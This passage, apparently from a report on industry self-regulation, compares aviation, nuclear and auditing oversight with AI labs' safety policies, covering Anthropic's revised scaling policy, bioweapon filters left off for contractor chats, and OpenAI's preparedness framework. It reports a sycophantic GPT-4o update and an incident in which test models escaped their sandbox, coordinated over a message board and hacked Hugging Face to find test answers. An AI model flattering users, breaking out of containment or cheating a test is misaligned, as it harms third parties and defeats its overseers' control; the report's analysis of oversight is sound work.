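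Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this and agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong interest in making the changes look small. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

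A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in such roles said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Like the auditors in Gujarat, these employees could lose work for telling the truth, but they risked their careers rather than one client.

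Besides the problems with delegation, the FAA responded inadequately to its own risk estimate. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Better protection for delegates would not have prevented this failure, because the FAA already had the warning from its own analysts.

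American aviation also became very safe while the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Delegation seems to work for routine parts that the regulator understands and could check itself if it had doubts. It is much riskier for a new system, when only the company knows that something important has changed. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chooses to do these checks and made it an offense for their supervisors to interfere.

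### Employees who tell someone

Most of the people who expose corporate fraud were not appointed to do so. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that employees revealed 19 percent of the cases they studied, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices company accounts, revealed only 6 percent. These figures come from a draft, but their published article (2010), which covered all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reached the same general conclusion.

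The percentages cover only frauds that were discovered, so they leave out any that auditors may have deterred, which could be many. Official checks can also improve. People whose job was to look for fraud uncovered 35 percent of cases before a 2002 law tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards.

Employees learn of a fraud early and understand it well, but they usually have good reason to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues found that employees seem to lose by speaking out, according to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud* (2010). The exception is fraud against the government, where US law lets a person who brings evidence to court keep part of the money recovered. This made employees more likely to come forward and did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits. A reward can therefore make up for some of the kind of career risk that kept Nokia's managers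 silent. But this reward comes out of recovered money, so it would not cover an engineer who warns that a machine might explode.

Most employees who report a problem do so inside the company first. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that a large number of reports could mean either that misconduct is widespread or that staff trust managers to act on it. The pattern of lawsuits and fines supports the second explanation. Welch also wrote in Security Magazine that secondhand reports were more valuable and more credible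 than companies had assumed.

A firm with an active hotline may be better run in other ways, so the hotline itself may not prevent the lawsuits. The finding is still useful to a board, because it means that a year without complaints should not reassure them. An internal system can even do harm if reports lead to no action. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, examined what happens when companies punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the researchers say is usual in practice. They also warn that a hotline can create a false impression that a company follows the rules. Laboratory subjects do not risk their jobs, so the experiment is better evidence that a hotline can backfire than of how often this happens.

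### What the successful checks needed

INPO's members shared the cost of one another's failures. Chemical companies also suffered from one another's accidents, but mainly through damage to their reputations, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can defend a reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that a company may join a self-regulation program and leave the effort to others. Shared liability works best when everyone who could cause the accident is a member, and when the bill is large, automatic and impossible to avoid through better publicity.

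The checks that changed companies' behavior were usually backed by an authority that could enforce them. The NRC could close a reactor, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) likewise concludes that effective programs rely on clear, impartial evaluation and on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government action. Independent inspectors are of limited use if the authority does not act, as when the FAA did not in Washington and after the first MAX crash.

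Auditing worked only when someone other than the company chose and paid the auditor, and someone else could repeat the auditor's measurements. Any law requiring audits of AI developers has to address both conditions. The second may be harder to meet, since experts don't yet agree on how to measure some of the dangers. When a regulator delegates checks to a company's own staff, it must also understand the product well enough to notice what the staff have left out.

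Confidential reporting worked in aviation because pilots make small mistakes every day that usually do no harm but occasionally kill people. Nuclear operators could learn from unplanned shutdowns in the same way, and refineries now count leaks for the same reason. People who report also need protection and need to see that someone fixes the problems they describe. If an industry's worst failure would come without a long series of smaller ones, it could copy NASA's forms and promise of immunity and still receive few reports that would help prevent that failure.

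## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Like the chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, it promised to police itself, and no outside body could penalize it for falling short. In February 2026 it withdrew the best-known part of the policy, a promise to pause if it could not keep its models' risks acceptable. Less than nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold much like one that could have required a pause under the old policy.

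### The promise and its escape clause

The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. If a model was going to reach a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and deployment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund quote the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

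The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government. A less careful competitor was now enough to justify lowering safeguards, and a fast-moving industry will usually have one. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the policy's commitments were conditional in principle.

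An escape clause is a waiver with its conditions set in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed strict terms for such clauses when it first described these policies. It said that a developer that used one should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and should be held accountable for going ahead. Holden Karnofsky quotes the proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR devise the policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its RSP. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his account is well informed but not independent.

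Anthropic changed the policy without invoking the clause. Karnofsky considered waiting until the company had to use it, but he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. Because it changed the policy early, Anthropic never had to make the admission METR had proposed.

Anthropic had relaxed smaller rules before. The policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses that the company voluntarily disclosed in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which relaxed a rule it had just broken, though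 its reason, to avoid rushed work, was sensible.

### Where the policy changed behavior

According to Karnofsky, the RSP's clearest success was protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. ASL-3 called for strong protection against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and Karnofsky thinks the researchers prioritized this work largely because of the RSP.

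Besides inventing the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated them. The responsible AI workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often failed to get this kind of cooperation when a launch was at stake.

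Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and published a report on why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky says that when someone later proposed changing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. There were 133 million of these, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier. Contractors may be less likely than strangers to want a biological weapon, but the gap opened as soon as the safeguards took effect and was still open when Karnofsky called them a partial success. As with BP's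 injury rate, an accurate count of blocked requests would not have revealed the problem, because the filters never processed these conversations.

It is also unclear how much the filters hinder a determined attacker. One critic who replied to Karnofsky's post estimated that about ten hours of effort would jailbreak basically any model, but admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours.

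The policy's effect on security was more mixed. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Karnofsky reports that some staff thought this included theft by sophisticated employees with authorized access. He considers that level of protection unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the controls it added on how fast data could leave its systems. In May 2025, the same month it declared the standard met, Anthropic settled the question by narrowing the standard. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders, whereas the policy had previously excluded only those working for a state.

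### Why the later targets failed

Karnofsky argues that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a faster 5K trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world record. The ASL-3 target for jailbreaks proved achievable, but the targets above it did not. People generally took the higher targets to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps stopping those hackers' jailbreaks too. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the corresponding thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the targets in time without pausing, possibly for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect.

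Anthropic (2026) supports Karnofsky in its announcement of version 3.0 by citing a report from the research institute RAND. According to the report, the highest level of security it defines is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that staff faced with such a target could either gamble on projects that would probably waste resources or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

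His remedy was to ask the people who would do the work what they could achieve. That probably produces better plans, but it ties the targets less closely to the danger. Anthropic had based the old targets on what it thought would make the risk low. If it cannot meet them in time, a more practical list may help staff reduce the risk, but completing that list does not make the risk low.

### The pressure not to declare a threshold

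When keeping a promise would badly hurt a company, the promise can also distort the tests that determine whether it applies. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the RSP would have required it to pause or slow down, which could have done the company extreme damage. Karnofsky also thought a pause would bring the public little benefit. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," but does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

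He may be right, and the pressure may still have done harm, because ambiguous evidence can reasonably support many different decisions. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months, and its testers put the chance that the first has crossed a threshold at 10 percent, the second at 20 percent, and so on. If declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would not hurt the company, managers might do so at 50 percent, with the fifth model. If it would halt the company, they might want to be 90 percent sure and wait for the ninth, eight months later. An outsider who examined any one of these decisions could find it defensible.

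Two of Anthropic's decisions allow a rough comparison of how much evidence it required. In May 2025, when it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, it did so because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It demanded more evidence for the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but conceded that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold.

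The comparison is imperfect, however, because crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own, not a pause. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, so it did much of the required work without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold.

To confirm Karnofsky's claim, an outsider would need the testers' estimates from before each decision and the standard of proof managers set before they saw the results. Independent reviewers could also judge the same evidence without knowing what Anthropic had concluded. If the company was only uncertain, it should sometimes have declared that a threshold had been reached earlier than the reviewers would, and sometimes later. If it was nearly always later, pressure would be the more likely explanation.

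METR has done something close to this for one later decision. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," the level that would meet its new threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the threshold had not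 been crossed.

The decision was defensible, but the public account of it was more confident than the evidence supported. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause by then, so fear of triggering a pause cannot explain the extra confidence. Karnofsky had predicted that honest reporting would be easier without the promise. That may be true, but this case suggests that removing one source of pressure was not enough to make the reporting accurate.

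### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund describe most of these changes:

| | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, starting with the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, AI progress at twice its earlier pace |
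| ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force |
| Future safeguards | Broad standards for two levels ahead | Specific, non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Assessing risk | Mainly reports on single models | Also a Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts with less demanding safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard that it can adopt at a similar cost. It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures.

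Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security, and has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky says caution is warranted because readers would tend to believe a reviewer with access to secrets even if the reviewer was unfair, and because many potential reviewers have social or financial ties to Anthropic's staff. He concedes that the requirement should ideally apply earlier.

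Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, of April 2026, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.2, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Judging by the Gujarat experiment, this could matter because Anthropic's managers no longer choose their reviewers alone. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The latest, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page.

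### Principled revision or broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests of dangerous abilities rarely produce clear results, so crossing a threshold does not persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And no company could meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

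Karnofsky goes further, saying unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He expects that if Anthropic stopped today, it would look deluded, its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire, and governments would do nothing. He also thinks a company in the lead can argue for a general slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but cannot define them well enough to commit in advance. He does not believe any leading AI company will slow down much because of such a commitment. OpenAI's pause in 2026 is relevant to that prediction.

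Critics object mainly that people relied on the promise. The critic who doubted the filters also reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company, insisted that Anthropic was on track to withstand government-backed hackers, and dismissed warnings that this was impossible. These are one opponent's recollections, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Karnofsky, a senior adviser on the policy, also writes that he began pushing for the new version in February 2025. For about a year, then, he was trying to remove a promise that Anthropic was still making to the public. He cites that year as proof that Anthropic cannot revise its commitments on a whim.

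California and other governments now require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic meets those requirements partly through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has complained about this arrangement. If a promise appears only in the RSP, a regulator may have no way to enforce it, and Anthropic can drop it without changing the compliance framework. But the separation also lets Anthropic promise more in the RSP than it would if breaking any of those promises carried a legal penalty.

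Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to see the change more favorably. They compare it with two alternatives, in which Anthropic kept its promise and fell behind, or kept it and used the escape clause. They prefer what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and offer more information, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

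### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Williams and Freund think the underlying difficulty is a real collective action problem. Karnofsky disagrees about its structure and strongly denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in the harsher of the two payoff tables for banks. He argues that if a leading company paused, some companies close behind would see an opportunity rather than a warning.

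That reason alone does not support Karnofsky's denial. In that table, a bank also profits when its rival stops, yet it still prefers both stopping to neither stopping. Karnofsky must also show that some developers would rather race than have everyone slow down. If he is right about them, even a well-monitored voluntary agreement would fail, and only governments could restrain those companies. He does accept that society cannot leave safety to the companies.

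Either view gives Anthropic a reason to seek binding rules, and Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. It did more in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and judged it not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state law.

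### The record since February 2026

Anthropic has kept to the new schedule so far. It published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, less than six months after the first. The 186-page report discloses the gap in the filters and the existence of an unreleased model. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from very low to low. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He still expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless.

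The Roadmap's first completed goals were modest. By April 2026 Anthropic had written an internal report on data retention and launched some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than finishing them. A third, more demanding goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this with an automated system on October 6, almost three months early, though Anthropic made that judgment itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has since added a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

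Outsiders have reviewed more than the policy requires, but on Anthropic's terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that the company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. It was stricter with METR's larger study of how much AI was speeding up its research, for which the team had access to internal data and staff from August to October 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. Readers therefore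 have to trust METR's conclusion, whereas in Gujarat a second engineer could repeat the auditor's measurement.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the unredacted study.

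The current policy does not require a halt when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, use AI to search those records for suspicious behavior by people or models, and test its models' goals more systematically. It also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says, in a passage Zinner quotes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

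Anthropic previously defined AI R&D-5 as a doubling of the pace of progress. It was one of the two thresholds that Karnofsky says would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Anthropic has since changed the definition, and it could have used the escape clause, so nobody can be sure that the old policy would have stopped it. But its leaders had expected to reach such thresholds within about two years, and they removed the requirement first. To a critic, this looks like abolishing a speed limit just before reaching it. Karnofsky had argued that revising the policy early was more honest than waiting until the last moment.

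### A resignation and a stock market listing

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning models with human intentions, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

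Few managers at Nokia would have dared to agree publicly with such a critic. Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic can state bad news openly, though we can't tell from it what less prominent employees leave out of their reports. Given his reply, ignorance would also be a poor explanation for anything Anthropic fails to do. In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, the company has recognized the danger, but it is uncertain how much it will give up to reduce it.

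Going public has made that sacrifice more visible. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. If investors value a company at $1 trillion and think a six-month pause would reduce that by 5 percent, its shareholders, including many employees, lose $50 billion as soon as it announces the pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. That ability, which its research threshold is supposed to flag as dangerous, is therefore central to its business plan.

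Anthropic's executives are better protected from impatient shareholders than Citigroup's Chuck Prince was. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares, so outside investors could not easily replace a chief executive who chose to pause. But the founders own a lot of stock, and together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

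The listing also gave Anthropic a reason to be candid, since investors can sue a company that misleads them. In its first filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened, and eight days after that it declared the threshold met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have done more than the RSP to make that declaration public, but it protects investors and does not require a company to make its models safe.

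In the same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The 2023 promise depended on tests whose results outsiders could ask to see, but this one depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so no outsider could establish that they had broken it.

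## OpenAI's commitments, the disputes over them and the 2026 pause

OpenAI still had a written promise to pause when Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026. That summer, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced model, Astra, for several weeks before releasing it in early September. By then, critics had been accusing OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments for more than two years.

### A fifth of its computing power

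In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team, and both left in May 2024. *OpenAI exodus* reports that Leike said OpenAI had starved the team of resources and broken its pledge. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent of the computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI broke up the team ten months into the four-year period the pledge covered.

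The evidence comes mostly from one departing leader and from people *Fortune* did not name, and the pledge was too loose for anyone to prove a breach. If OpenAI had 50,000 chips in July 2023, a fifth would have been 10,000. The team might have expected 10,000 chips in each of the four years, or 2,500 a year, or hardly any until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI owed almost nothing by May 2024. If the company's stock then grew to 500,000 chips, even the most generous reading would have given the team 2 percent of it. To make the pledge enforceable, OpenAI would have had to state an amount for each quarter and let someone outside the company confirm it.

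### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in a May 2 post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. Managers chose to trust the good results over the testers' impression, and OpenAI later called that the wrong decision.

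The numbers were a proxy metric, like BP's injury rate, and a particularly bad one for detecting flattery. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. The trial also measured whether users liked the result, so it was likely to repeat the training's error rather than catch it. Only the testers judged the model by something other than user approval. OpenAI promised to give such judgments more weight and to block a launch over bad behavior even when the metrics looked good.

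### High and Critical

OpenAI's safety framework, first published in December 2023, would not have stopped the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity they work like this:

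| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model can do** | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful security flaws automatically | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal |
| **Before release** | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
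| **During development** | Security controls, plus safeguards against a misaligned model if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires |

OpenAI promises to halt only until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so read literally, the halt ends when it finishes writing the standard. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so writing them down is not enough, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Like Anthropic with its upper safety levels, OpenAI had left the Critical standard blank. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

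A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them. The chief executive is also responsible for the schedule, unlike the independent authority that investigators recommended for NASA after the Columbia accident.

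The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These terms are closer than Anthropic's were to those METR had proposed. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 statements on Astra.

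### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models would probably reach the High risk level in cybersecurity (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026, was the first to reach it. Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that this level required. OpenAI denied this, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). California's SB 53 had made such safety commitments legally binding a month earlier, so OpenAI faced a possible fine.

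OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

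The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's table, but in the column that describes the danger. The next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, includes safeguards against misalignment without that condition, and this favors the critics. A second table gives OpenAI some support. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is at High or Critical, but in the row on long-range autonomy, so one could read it as covering only models with that ability. OpenAI's reading is possible, but most people would first read the framework differently.

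The dispute was mainly about the burden of proof. OpenAI could have accepted the requirement and offered the same evidence, because one way to meet the misalignment standard is to show that a model cannot act autonomously. But it would then have had to show that the model lacked the ability, whereas on its own reading it was enough that the model "did not demonstrate" autonomy in tests. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and was using substitutes, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for working alone. With evidence this uncertain, the burden of proof could decide the outcome, as it had for Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

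OpenAI had almost two months' notice that the rule was about to apply. It could have used that time to change the wording and give its reasons. Instead, it gave its interpretation of the rule in the safety report published with the model. At that point, any other interpretation would have put it in breach. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face incident

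In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarizes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. About 1,200 agents, each an instance of a model working on a task, had shared messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

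OpenAI had foreseen this kind of event. In its April 2025 framework, it described models that could bypass its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring, and warned that they could compromise its ability to track every other risk. It had more specific signs closer to the event, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May and a security tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

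Hindsight may make those warnings look clearer than they were. To judge the June alert fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had been harmless, and whether anyone who could have stopped the tests saw it. OpenAI's failure to monitor widely enough is harder to dispute. The company monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It later found that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they had been off for the test. Anthropic's filters similarly could not protect the conversations they never processed.

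Several critics argued that the models had already reached Critical and that OpenAI therefore had to halt. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" they had (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but noted that the wording left room for argument. One of the two definitions of Critical requires exploits of all severity levels in *many* critical systems, which a single break-in does not establish. The other requires a model to devise a new strategy against a well-protected target when given only a general goal. That is closer to what happened, but people could disagree about how new the attack was or how well protected Hugging Face was. OpenAI did not answer *Fortune*'s question about the threshold. It later called Astra its first Critical model, which implies that it had placed these models lower.

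The incident also weakened the position OpenAI had taken in February. The models had worked for days without direction, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that the models' autonomy was no longer in doubt.

### From the pause to the release

OpenAI's actions over the next six weeks can be set beside what its framework required:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
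|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | A halt only if a model had reached Critical, which OpenAI had not said |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical; a halt if it had, until a Critical standard existed |
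| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it was rewriting the framework | Nothing firm, but OpenAI had expected to finish an update before any model reached Critical |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | A specified Critical standard and sufficient safeguards, if the model was Critical |
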